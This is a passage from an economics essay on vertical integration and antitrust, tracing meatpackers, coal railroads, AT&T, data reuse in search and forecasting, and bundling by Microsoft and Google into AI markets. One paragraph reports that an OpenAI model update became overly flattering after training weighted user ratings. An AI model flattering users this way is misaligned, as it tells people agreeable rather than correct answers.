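The timing supports Aduddell and Cain. The four largest firms slaughtered 43.8% of hogs in 1920 and 44.3% in 1940, so their share had not fallen after twenty years under the decree. Their share of cattle fell most steeply between 1940 and 1960. Aduddell and Cain accept, however, that the decree discouraged the packers from owning refrigerator cars, and acknowledge that other scholars give it more credit.

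But the decree was mainly about foods other than meat, so the packers' share of meat is an odd test of it. The packers did leave the grocery trade, and we can't know whether they would have dominated it otherwise. Aduddell and Cain's evidence suggests the danger was smaller than the government thought, at least for products like rice. The figures for poultry and cheese were more worrying, but the decree did not make the packers leave those trades.

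Beef packing is now far more concentrated than it was in 1920. The four largest packers' share of fed cattle (cattle fattened for slaughter) rose from 36% in 1980 to 85% in 2012, according to Adjemian's *Buyer concentration grows in U.S. cattle markets* (2016). *Concentration in the Beef Packing Sector* (2025), from the Meat Institute, the industry's trade body, gives a share of about 81%, citing the US Department of Agriculture's most recent report. Federal officials were still using 85% in 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Expands Beef Price Investigation to Major Retailers*. The four largest packers are now Tyson, Cargill, JBS and National Beef, and the Justice Department is investigating whether their market position has raised prices.

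In the early 1980s, Aduddell and Cain estimated that a plant could reach the lowest possible unit cost by slaughtering about 26,000 to 30,000 cattle a year, so small packers could compete with large ones. They did not foresee the increase in concentration that followed. By 2025, eleven plants that could each handle over a million cattle a year accounted for 47.3% of all cattle slaughter, according to WLJ's *U.S. beef packing industry structure*. The USDA Economic Research Service considers consolidation among large plants a major cause of the increase in concentration. The new leading packers reached their position by slaughtering cattle on a huge scale, without the rail cars or grocery business that the old packers had.

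### Railroads and their coal

The packers also used their money to win hotels as customers. In 1917 Swift lent New York's Ansonia Hotel $75,000 on the understanding that Swift would supply its kitchen. The Federal Trade Commission compared such deals to railroads buying coal mines half a century earlier to make sure they had coal to carry.

The railroads of eastern Pennsylvania came to control most American anthracite, the hard coal that heated homes in the north-eastern cities. Independent mine owners needed the same railroads to reach their customers. A high freight rate was a cost to an independent mine, but when a railroad charged it to a mine it owned, the money stayed within the same business. A railroad could therefore charge high rates, let its mining company report losses, and still profit overall. When rail cars were scarce, it could also send them to its own mines first.

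In 1906 the US Supreme Court held that a railroad had acted illegally by carrying its own coal for less than its published rate. The Chesapeake and Ohio had agreed to supply coal to another railroad, the New Haven, for $2.75 a ton. Buying the coal and shipping it by sea on the final stretch cost $2.47 a ton. That left 28 cents for the rail journey, for which other shippers had to pay $1.45, so the railroad was in effect giving its own coal a discount of $1.17 a ton.

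Later that year Congress went further with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act. From May 1908, the clause barred railroads from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced them, owned them or had any interest in them. It made exceptions for timber and for supplies the railroad needed for its own use.

The clause had a large loophole almost from the start. In 1909, in a case about the Delaware and Hudson, the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad that merely owned shares in a mining company had no "interest" in that company's coal. The court also let a railroad carry coal it had mined if it had genuinely sold the coal first. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western promptly set up a separate coal company, offered the shares to its own stockholders, and sold the company its coal at the mine. The court rejected this arrangement in 1915 because the coal company had to buy all its coal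 from the railroad and so was hardly an independent buyer.

The government did not win a Supreme Court ruling breaking up the Reading's combination of railroad and coal company until 1920, and it relied on general antitrust law as well as the clause. In 1936 the Court allowed a railway owned by US Steel to carry the products of its sister companies. Congress dropped the clause in 1995, long after oil and gas had replaced anthracite in most homes.

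Two companies could be separate on paper and still have the same owners. A railroad whose shareholders also owned a coal mine still had a reason to favour that mine's coal, whatever the contracts said.

### AT&T's wires and patents

By the 1940s AT&T's Bell System served more than four-fifths of American telephones and carried nearly all long-distance calls. It had earlier tried to use its wires to enter radio. In 1922 it opened a station in New York, and it refused to rent long-distance lines to most rival stations that wanted to share programmes. Those stations had to use telegraph lines, which carried sound badly. AT&T sold its station in 1926 and then made its money from broadcasting by renting out lines.

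AT&T's expansion into equipment lasted much longer. The company owned Western Electric, which made most of the equipment that Bell's local telephone companies bought. Regulators limited what these companies could charge for calls but generally let them recover their costs, so if Western Electric raised its prices, the local companies could pass much of the increase on to callers. The one-monopoly-profit argument fails here because AT&T could earn profits on equipment that regulators would not let it earn on calls.

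In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined the Bell System to regulated communications and government work. AT&T also had to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000, without royalties to almost any American company that asked. It could charge reasonable fees for later patents.

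These patents included the transistor, and more than half were useful mainly outside telecommunications. A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) counts how often other companies cited Bell's patents before and after the decree. It compares this with citations to other firms' patents of the same age and technology that had been cited about as often before the decree.

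Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group in the first five years. The increase came mostly from small and young companies, and only outside the telephone equipment industry. Inside that industry, companies could use Bell's technology for free but had few customers, because the local Bell companies kept buying from Western Electric. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that opening patents works only if the owner can't exclude the patents' users from the market.

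Citations are an imperfect measure, since many patents are worth little and many useful products involve no patent. Outside telecommunications, the decree both opened the patents and kept AT&T out, so a start-up making transistors knew it would never have to compete with the inventor for ordinary customers. The study can't fully separate these two effects. The result might also differ for a company that expected to lose its patents, since it might do less research in the first place.

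The ban on other businesses also had unintended effects. AT&T's researchers wrote the Unix operating system around 1970, but the company could not sell it as an ordinary commercial product. It therefore licensed Unix cheaply to universities, where the system became very influential.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974. This time it accused AT&T of obstructing rivals in long-distance calls and equipment, who needed to connect to Bell's local wires. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its local telephone business became seven independent regional companies. At first these could not offer long-distance service between regions or make equipment. This was structural separation, a rule that bars the owner of an essential service from competing with the businesses that depend on it. (Laws that separate banking from commerce follow a similar principle.)

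The local companies no longer had a reason to favour AT&T's long-distance service, and the settlement required them to give AT&T's competitors equal connections. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to little more than half by the mid-1990s. The settlement also freed AT&T to enter other industries. AT&T went into computers but did not succeed, despite its money and research. It bought the manufacturer NCR in 1991 for more than $7 billion and spun it off five years later after heavy losses.

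### How data and compute differ from rail cars and wires

Each of these companies needed an asset for its main business and could use it in another at little extra cost. Their rivals depended on those assets to different degrees. An independent coal mine could not do business without the railroad, but grocers could manage without the packers' cars and mostly wanted the railroads to serve them as well as they served the packers. A cloud company that competes with its own customers is more like the coal railroads, at least where those customers can't easily switch providers.

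A cloud company with idle chips can train its own model on them almost for free, much as a meatpacker could fill a half-empty rail car with canned fruit. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce. A developer is also more mobile than a mine, because it can send its work to a data centre on another continent, although moving large amounts of data and software may be expensive.

Data is more like AT&T's patents, since data and inventions are both nonrival. But a patent publicly explains the invention, while companies can keep their data secret. Much of that data is also about people who may not want it shared. And a competitor might need new data continuously, whereas a transistor maker needed only a licence.

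A decree like the packers' would be harder to write for AI. A court could easily tell whether Armour was selling coffee. One foundation model can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, so a list of forbidden trades would be hard to draw up and soon out of date. Ownership is likely to be a problem too, because large cloud companies hold stakes in AI developers that use their data centres. The coal cases show how much can depend on whether a court treats shares as an interest in the business.

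The packers' rail cars lost much of their value because trucks did the same job. Training methods that need less computing power could similarly help newcomers to AI. But unlike trucks, which did not make rail cars more useful, these methods would also let the company with the most chips train more or larger models.

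## Reusing data from one market in another

Data from one product may be of little use in another, unlike a meatpacker's rail car, which could carry canned fruit as easily as beef. A company can gain from data by collecting more of the same kind, reusing it in another product, or combining different kinds of data about the same people or things. People discussing "big data" often treat these as one effect, although the evidence for each is different.

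### More rows, more columns

*Economies of scope in data aggregation* (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset as a spreadsheet. Each row is an observation, such as one patient, and each column is a variable, such as age or blood pressure. Adding rows gives economies of scale, while adding columns about the same patients gives what the paper calls economies of scope in data aggregation. Reuse, by contrast, means using the unchanged spreadsheet in a second product.

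Reuse saves money because the company collects the data only once. If collecting it costs 10 and each of two products costs another 5 to make, one company can make both for 20, while two companies that each collect the data would spend 30. This saving doesn't explain why the same company should make both products, since it could sell a copy of the data to someone else. The economist David Teece argued in the early 1980s that companies expand to use their spare capacity when they can't easily sell or rent it out. Data is often hard to sell because customers may object and the buyer may turn out to be a competitor.

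Companies can also compete to collect data, even though one company's use of data doesn't stop another from using the same data. When someone spends an hour on one social media app, a rival app gets no data from that hour.

### Why each improvement takes more data

Amazon predicts how many of each product it will sell every week so that it can stock its warehouses. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied how the accuracy of these forecasts depends on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to

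1/√N + 1/√T

N is the number of products in a category, and T is the number of weeks of sales history for each product. Some error remains however much data Amazon has, because demand is partly random.

Halving either term takes four times as much data, because √(4T) is twice √T. With 25 weeks of history, 1/√T is 0.2. It falls to 0.1 after 100 weeks and to 0.05 after 400, so the first halving takes 75 more weeks and the second takes 300.

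| Products (N) | Weeks (T) | 1/√N | 1/√T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 40,000 | 25 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

In this illustration, which gives the two terms equal weight, quadrupling the number of products reduces the sum by only about 2%, while quadrupling the amount of history nearly halves it. In the model, selling more of each product doesn't change the percentage error. A large shop that expects to sell 1,100 kettles and sells 1,000 has the same percentage error as a small one that expects to sell 110 and sells 100.

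Bajari and colleagues compared this theory with five years of Amazon's weekly forecasts and actual sales in 36 product lines. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, though by less and less. Adding products to a line barely helped, except in new lines with only a few thousand products. Amazon's forecasting team told the economists that it did not train its models on all its data. Forecasts also improved over the years for reasons other than the amount of data, and Bajari and colleagues attributed this improvement to better models and computers.

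Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and his co-authors worked for the company as staff or contractors. They acknowledge that better technology may explain part of the apparent benefit of longer histories. Still, the results are evidence against a simple data feedback loop in which every new product improves the forecasts for all the others. If data on more headphones barely improves the forecasts for other headphones, it probably does even less for shoes. A retailer entering a new product line would then start with little useful history, however much data it had on other products.

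### Search engines and rare queries

Additional data should matter more in internet search, because people type so many different queries that even a large search engine has seen some of them only a few times.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested this with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 they drew 5,000 queries, 1,000 from each of five levels of popularity. Cliqz kept its algorithm the same and produced results for every query with 12 different amounts of data, from 0.1% of its records of past clicks to all of them. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

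For popular queries, the results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and people rated them about as highly as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's, but they were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Klein and colleagues conclude that small search engines need access to a larger rival's data to compete, though this probably wouldn't be enough. They don't know whether more data would have let Cliqz catch up with Google, and the company announced its closure soon after the experiment.

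Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in this study. But that figure comes from users of Cliqz's own software, and a query that came up once a week among them might be common on Google. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing over a year were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

A small company can also use results produced from a larger company's data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with a Chinese company whose app suggests searches as people type. The app drew some of its suggestions from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company removed these suggestions for a random part of a group of more than 2.3 million users. Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The researchers also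 estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, which implies that the removal reduced clicks on the top result by just under 1%.

Clicks on suggestions were down 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% in the last few. The drop was smaller for queries on which the company had built up more data of its own, so Lei and colleagues think relying on the leader's suggestions had slowed its learning. A newcomer that gets a leader's help may therefore do better at first but take longer to become independent.

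### Why better data might not win users

Even if a company's data improves its product, people may not notice or care. Allcott and colleagues studied this in a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. At the start, 96% of them did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches before, during and after the experiment. The researchers kept one group as a control and assigned the others to three treatments.

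| Group | What the researchers asked Google users to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Switch to Bing for two days for $10, with no later reminder | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |
| Switch bonus | Use Bing for two weeks for $1, $10 or $25, then choose again | 33% of those who switched for $10 kept Bing |

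Very few people switched when simply asked to choose, so the effort of changing a setting did not explain why they stayed on Google. But of the people who were paid $10 to switch to Bing, a third wanted to keep using it after two weeks. Of those who chose to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Many people had underestimated Bing because they had never used it.

Of the people in the default-change group who stayed with Bing, about 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Many people had only weak preferences. A $1 payment raised Bing's share to 31%, though $25 raised it only to 74%.

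The researchers also made Bing worse for some users by reversing the order of its results. Those users rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fall of about 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model based on these results to simulate the US desktop market. If everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Requiring people to choose a search engine when they install Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points but leave each user about $73 worse off per year, because many who prefer Google would never switch back. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose worked better, cutting Google's share by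 15 points while leaving users about as well off as before.

To estimate the value of data, the researchers took 43,991 queries that were absent from Bing's records for the previous year and followed them for the next 12 months. They measured how often people clicked on the top result. They counted only changes in this rate that came from Bing putting a different result at the top, because the rate could also change if different people were searching. Going from one search to 5,000 raised a query's rate by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point each time the number of searches doubled. They calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

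In the simulation, giving Bing this data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9% and was worth about one cent per user per year. Most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and only on new queries. They also left out phones, where switching may be harder.

These estimates are consistent with the Cliqz experiment, because Bing already had far more data than Cliqz and so had less to gain from Google's. A small search engine could improve a lot with shared data, but it would still have to persuade people to try it. A large company entering a new market can do that more easily, so its existing audience may help it more than its existing data.

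### Combining data about the same people

A company that operates in several markets can add more variables about each person to its data, as well as more people. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues measured how much additional variables improve predictions, using health and related data from the Netherlands. They kept the number of people the same, added variables step by step, and trained several machine-learning models to predict people's health. A 1% increase in the number of variables raised accuracy by 0.087% to 0.132%. If that rate held, doubling the variables would raise accuracy by about 6% to 10%.

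Each added variable helped more than the last until about three-quarters of the variables were in the dataset, and then the gains began to shrink. Variables helped more when they were less correlated with those already there. For example, a patient's weight in pounds adds nothing if the doctor already has it in kilograms. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues suggest that this also explains the Amazon results, because sales of one product contain little information about demand for another.

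Companies that track people across the web can use such combinations to sell advertising aimed at particular groups. Ullrich, Hannane and colleagues (2024), in *Returns to Data*, tested how well browsing records predict consumers' characteristics. Adding more users and websites improved the predictions by less and less. Adding demographic data improved them considerably, and Google, Facebook and Amazon can add such data on a very large scale because people use so many of their services. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that small companies may be unable to catch up despite diminishing returns to data, although data sharing could narrow the gap.

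The largest trackers also see more of what people do. Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues (2022) found that Facebook could track about 40% of the browsing time of a representative sample of American internet users, whether or not they used Facebook. The German article *Daten als Wettbewerbsvorteil* (Ullrich, Hannane and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google could observe users on more than 80% of common websites, weighted by clicks. Google's returns to extra data also diminished more slowly than its competitors'.

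This is better evidence of an advantage across markets than the studies of search or retail forecasts. But it concerns predictions about people, which are most valuable in advertising, where Google and Facebook were already strong. It doesn't show that the same profiles would help either company make a better car or write better software.

### Entering a market to get its data

A company may also enter a second market mainly to collect data that protects its position in the first. Condorelli and Padilla (2024), in *Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying*, offer a theory of how this could work. Envelopment means that a platform enters another platform's market by combining the other's functions with its own for the users they share. In this theory, the company combines data by tying its privacy policies together, so that people can use the new service only if they let the company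 pool their data from all its services.

The theory has two markets, each with a monopolist. The primary market makes heavy use of data, and the secondary market produces it. *Does Envelopment through Data Advantage Call for New Regulation?* (Langus and Lipatov, 2021) retells the economists' example of Google in search advertising and Fitbit in fitness trackers. In it, Fitbit could use its location data to enter advertising. Google anticipates this and enters the tracker market first. It offers customers such a good deal that it wins them and gets their data, and without that data Fitbit can't enter advertising profitably.

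Google wins this contest because it has more to lose. Suppose it earns 100 from advertising as a monopolist, and that if Fitbit entered, Google would earn 50 and Fitbit 20. If the two make equally good trackers, Fitbit would accept a loss of up to 20 on trackers to keep its data, since it could earn that back in advertising. Google would accept a loss of up to 50, so it can outbid Fitbit with an offer that costs it just over 20. Even if setting up the tracker business costs another 10, Google ends up with almost 70 instead of 50.

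People who buy trackers benefit from this contest, but advertisers lose the chance of a second seller. Compass Lexecon's *Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (2020), an interview with Padilla, says that consumers are typically worse off overall. As in Carlton and Waldman's theory, the monopolist wants to protect its core market, but here it keeps the challenger away from data instead of early sales. Condorelli and Padilla's companion policy article, *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World* (2020), adds that the combined data may help pay for the services in the market the company enters.

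Langus and Lipatov object to almost every assumption. They doubt that Fitbit was ever likely to challenge Google in search advertising, with or without location data. Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Apple were more credible challengers, and Apple, Samsung and Huawei already made wearable devices. Google may have wanted Fitbit simply to compete with those three.

Their other objections concern the theory itself. It works only if Google moves first and wins most of the customers before Fitbit can enter advertising. Fitbit must also have no useful data from its earlier years, which is an odd assumption about a company that already dominates its market. Finally, the theory assumes that only one company can get the data, but two companies can serve different customers, and both can collect data from people who use both products.

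The outcome also changes if the challenger offers something new. If Fitbit could earn 60 from a different kind of advertising service, and Google would still lose only 50, Fitbit would outbid Google for the data. The theory works best when the challenger would mostly take existing business from the monopolist.

These are good reasons not to ban such entry in general, and Langus and Lipatov want authorities to judge each case separately. But these reasons don't rule out the mechanism. The measurements of search and forecasting suggest that a company with less data of the same kind can often do nearly as well, so an all-or-nothing data advantage is unlikely there. Such an advantage is more plausible when the second market supplies a kind of data that the core market can't produce, as in the web-tracking study.

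Google eventually bought Fitbit. The European Commission approved the purchase in December 2020 on the condition that Google would not use European customers' health data from Fitbit devices for search advertising for at least ten years. Padilla had preferred this general kind of remedy, which keeps the data separate but lets the company enter the market.

### General models and private archives

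Developers start by training foundation models on huge amounts of text and images from the public web. This changes how much a company's own data is worth, because that data adds value only if it contains something the web doesn't.

The returns to more training text diminish even faster for language models than in the formula for Amazon's forecasts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a language model's error that depends on the amount of training data is inversely proportional to that amount raised to the power of 0.28, so halving that part of the error takes about 12 times as much data. A later reanalysis by the research group Epoch AI put the exponent closer to 0.37, which means six or seven times as much.

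Bloomberg, the financial information company, conducted an early test of training a language model on a specialised archive. In March 2023 its researchers described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on about 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and a similar amount of general text. It did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

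Within months, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model at the time. GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests. It correctly answered about 76% of one set of questions about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

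OpenAI had also used far more computing power, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. Most of Bloomberg's financial text wasn't exclusive, because it came from the web. Only about 5 billion tokens were Bloomberg's own articles and similar material. The comparison also used public tests, which may not reflect what Bloomberg's customers need. Bloomberg can still sell live prices and news, because even a well-trained general model has to look these up.

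*A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) describes a mechanism that fits this history. When a company has little data and only simple methods of analysis, more of one makes the other more useful. Once it has plenty of either, they start to become substitutes. A company with a large archive can then fall behind a rival whose algorithms improve faster.

Video may be a better example of an exclusive archive. Google owns YouTube, whose terms of service forbid other companies from downloading its videos in bulk. In June 2025 Google confirmed to CNBC that it uses some of the videos to train its AI models, including the video generator Veo 3. The European Commission began investigating in December 2025 whether this puts competing developers at an unfair disadvantage. ByteDance and Kuaishou also run large video apps and have released video generators.

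But Google can't easily stop other companies from using YouTube videos, because anyone can watch them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to get training text. OpenAI has also released video generators without owning a comparable archive. Owning YouTube probably saves Google money and legal trouble, but these examples don't show that competitors need it.

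### Learning from users' work

An AI company also collects data that never appears on the web. When someone uses an assistant to repair a program or revise a contract, the log may contain the request, several failed attempts, the person's corrections and the version they finally accepted. Competitors can't easily find such records elsewhere, so the records could drive a data feedback loop.

There is some evidence that such records improve a product. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said it keeps retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people accept. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is a favourable case, because programmers accept or reject a suggestion within seconds and the company gets a huge number of these decisions every day.

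Training on people's reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had probably weakened the training signals that limited flattery. More ratings would not have solved the problem, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

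Companies can't use all their logs either. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agreed, and these customers do much of the specialised work that a developer would most like to learn from. That August, Anthropic began asking ordinary users for permission to train on their conversations, so it evidently expected the conversations to be useful.

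In early 2025, a company did not need many users to catch up with a leading model. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT, released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, a competitor gained the leader's advantage through the leader's own product, much as the Chinese search app had drawn on the leading search engine's suggestions.

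The search studies suggest that usage data could still give a company a lasting lead on rare tasks. Even a fairly small developer soon has enough examples of popular requests, as with popular search queries. A rare task, such as repairing an obscure accounting system, may appear only in the logs of a company with very many customers. But a language model can apply what it learns from one task to another, so a rare task may need fewer examples of its own. To measure the value of its logs, a developer would have to train the same model several times with different amounts of them, as Cliqz did with its search records, and test each version on both common and rare tasks.

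### Data that machines generate

Developers can also have a model produce its own training data, as DeepSeek did with an experimental version of R1. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, a program checked its answers, and training reinforced the kinds of reasoning that had led to correct ones. Its score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71% without any worked solutions by people. The method suits tasks whose answers software can check. Records of human judgement remain valuable for tasks where it helps less, such as writing a legal argument or a sales letter.

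DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own models, to train smaller open-weight models from other developers. The smaller models became much better at reasoning, although their developers had not collected the data or paid for DeepSeek's original training.

This fits a broader finding in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) that access to computing power helped companies with a lot of data most, widening their lead, while access to processed data helped companies with weaker AI catch up. Processed data here means data already put into a usable form, as distinct from raw data. The paper uses company data from 2000 to 2023 to study two events that made AI more powerful or easier to use: the launch of Amazon's cloud service in 2006 and the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

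Machine-generated examples are processed data in this sense, and they spread easily once a developer releases them or lets others use the model that writes them. Producing them takes a lot of computing power because the model may have to attempt each problem many times. A developer that relies on this method therefore needs more chips, though it can manage with fewer users.

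## Bundling and default placement, from Windows to AI assistants

A company with a billion users can offer all of them a new product almost at once. The Bing experiment suggested that such an audience may help a company in a second market more than its data does, because few people look for an alternative to a product that already works. Microsoft and Google both used their audiences this way, and long court cases documented in detail how they did it.

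### From installed base to market share

When a company pre-installs a new product, its existing users come across it before they see a competitor's. Making the product the default has a stronger effect, because users' requests then go to it unless they change the setting, which some don't know exists.

Price matters too. Suppose an office manager thinks an independent messaging tool is worth $12 a month per employee and a software giant's tool is worth $9. If the first costs $8 and the second $6, the independent tool is the better deal, because it is worth $4 more than its price and the giant's tool is worth only $3 more. But if the giant includes its tool at no extra charge in an office suite the firm already buys, that $3 advantage over price becomes $9. The independent company would then have to cut its price below $3 to win the customer back, even though it has the better product.

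The new product may also connect to the user's existing files, calendar and contacts, which makes it more useful but also more inconvenient to leave. Finally, the company can restrict rivals, for example by paying phone makers not to install rivals' products or by withholding the technical connections rivals need. Customers often like pre-installation and connected files, but restrictions on rivals are harder to defend and have caused much of the legal trouble.

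### Internet Explorer

In January 1996 Netscape's Navigator had about 80% of web browser use and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 5%, according to estimates that the judge in the American case against Microsoft later cited. By November 1997 the figures were 55% and 36%. A few years later Internet Explorer had more than 90%.

Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away with Windows and barred computer makers from removing its icon. It also gave AOL, then the largest American internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop. In return, AOL promoted Internet Explorer and almost stopped distributing Netscape's competing browser, Navigator.

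Internet Explorer was also getting better during these years, so its rise doesn't by itself prove the power of distribution. Economists working for the government tried to separate the effect of distribution from that of quality by comparing internet providers. Among subscribers of AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe, Internet Explorer's share rose from about 22% in January 1997 to 87% in August 1998. Among subscribers of providers that favoured neither browser, it rose only from about 20% to 30%. AOL's customers were probably less experienced than most and less likely to install a browser themselves, but it's hard to explain such a large gap by that alone.

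The government sued in 1998, and in 2000 the judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court reversed that order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. Carlton and Waldman also explain the tie as a way to protect that monopoly. Under a settlement approved in 2002, computer makers could hide Internet Explorer and promote other browsers, and Microsoft had to give other software companies more technical information.

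This came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. Internet Explorer began to lose market share only after Firefox was released in 2004, and Google's Chrome overtook it around 2012. Every Windows computer still came with Internet Explorer, but Microsoft had neglected it for years and the newer browsers were faster. The settlement may have helped by stopping Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed Chrome. But most people downloaded Chrome themselves, often after seeing an ad for it on Google's search page.

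In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same for it as for the full version, so customers had no reason to choose it, and Microsoft sold fewer than 2,000 copies in the first few months.

### Teams

Microsoft launched Teams, its tool for workplace messaging and video meetings, in 2017 and included it in its office suites. In July 2019 Teams had 13 million daily users, slightly more than Slack, its main rival in messaging. It had 75 million in April 2020, when the pandemic had closed offices, and 145 million a year later. These figures don't measure market share, and much of the growth would have happened without the bundling. Zoom, which had no office suite to build on, also grew enormously in the same months. Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020, and Salesforce bought it the following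 year for about $28 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* describes how the Teams case ended in September 2025. The Commission had provisionally concluded that Microsoft had tied Teams to its office programs since at least April 2019, and that rivals' tools did not work well enough with programs such as Outlook. Microsoft promised to sell suites without Teams at a lower price, let rival tools connect to its programs, and let customers take their messages elsewhere. After competitors and customers commented, it increased the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50%. The promises last seven years, except those on connecting rival tools and moving data, which last ten. The Commission made them binding without ruling that Microsoft had broken the law.

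The price difference corrects the mistake of the media player case. But it may be too small to undo the effects of the tie, because a business that has held its meetings in Teams since 2020 would have to retrain its staff to save a small sum per person. Microsoft's *Evolving our productivity offerings* sets the saving at €1 for one suite for frontline workers, which the promises did not cover. Microsoft had already begun selling suites without Teams in Europe in October 2023, and there is little sign that many customers have switched to other products since then.

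Choi and colleagues doubt that Microsoft was protecting its core market this time, since people can use Teams without Office. They think it was trying to gain power in a new market. The Commission suspected both, because companies that buy one large suite are less likely to buy individual programs from specialists.

### Google's route through Android and Chrome

Google bought Android in 2005 and released Chrome in 2008. Both gave it more control over the places where people start a search, which had largely belonged to other companies. Google lets phone makers use Android for free, but it attaches conditions to the app store that most buyers expect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes these conditions. The brief presents one side of the case, but most of its facts come from the trial court's findings.

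To get Google's app store, a phone maker had to put Google's search box on the home screen and install Chrome, which uses Google search by default. Phone makers could add a second browser and search box, but because duplicates annoy customers, only Samsung did. Google then paid phone makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they didn't install or promote rival search engines.

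Google had a similar arrangement with Apple. The first licence let Apple offer other search engines too. In 2005 Google began to worry that Yahoo might replace it, and offered Apple a share of revenue in return for being the only default in Apple's Safari browser. Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and again in 2012, and Google refused. By 2022 Google was paying Apple $20 billion a year.

Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had 6%. On mobile devices, Google's share was nearly 95%. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search and in the text advertisements that appear beside results. He found that about half of American searches passed through defaults covered by Google's exclusive contracts. Google paid $26.3 billion for these defaults in 2021, nearly four times all its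 other search costs combined. Another 20% of searches came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves.

The judge objected that these contracts kept Google dominant, although Google had not needed them to become dominant, since it already had 80% of the market in 2009. The contracts denied rivals the searches they needed to improve their engines, and gave Apple a reason not to build its own. Google used 13 months of user data to train one part of its ranking system, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Investors treated search as a "no fly zone". Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help, but it closed its search engine within four years.

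Google replies that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Bing experiment suggests this is only partly true, because Google's lead also comes from habit and people's unfamiliarity with the alternatives.

### The search remedies and generative AI

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because he thought the link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance was too weak to justify a sale. Google may no longer demand exclusivity, but it can still pay to be the default as long as its partners can change the default every year and choose a different one for uses such as private browsing.

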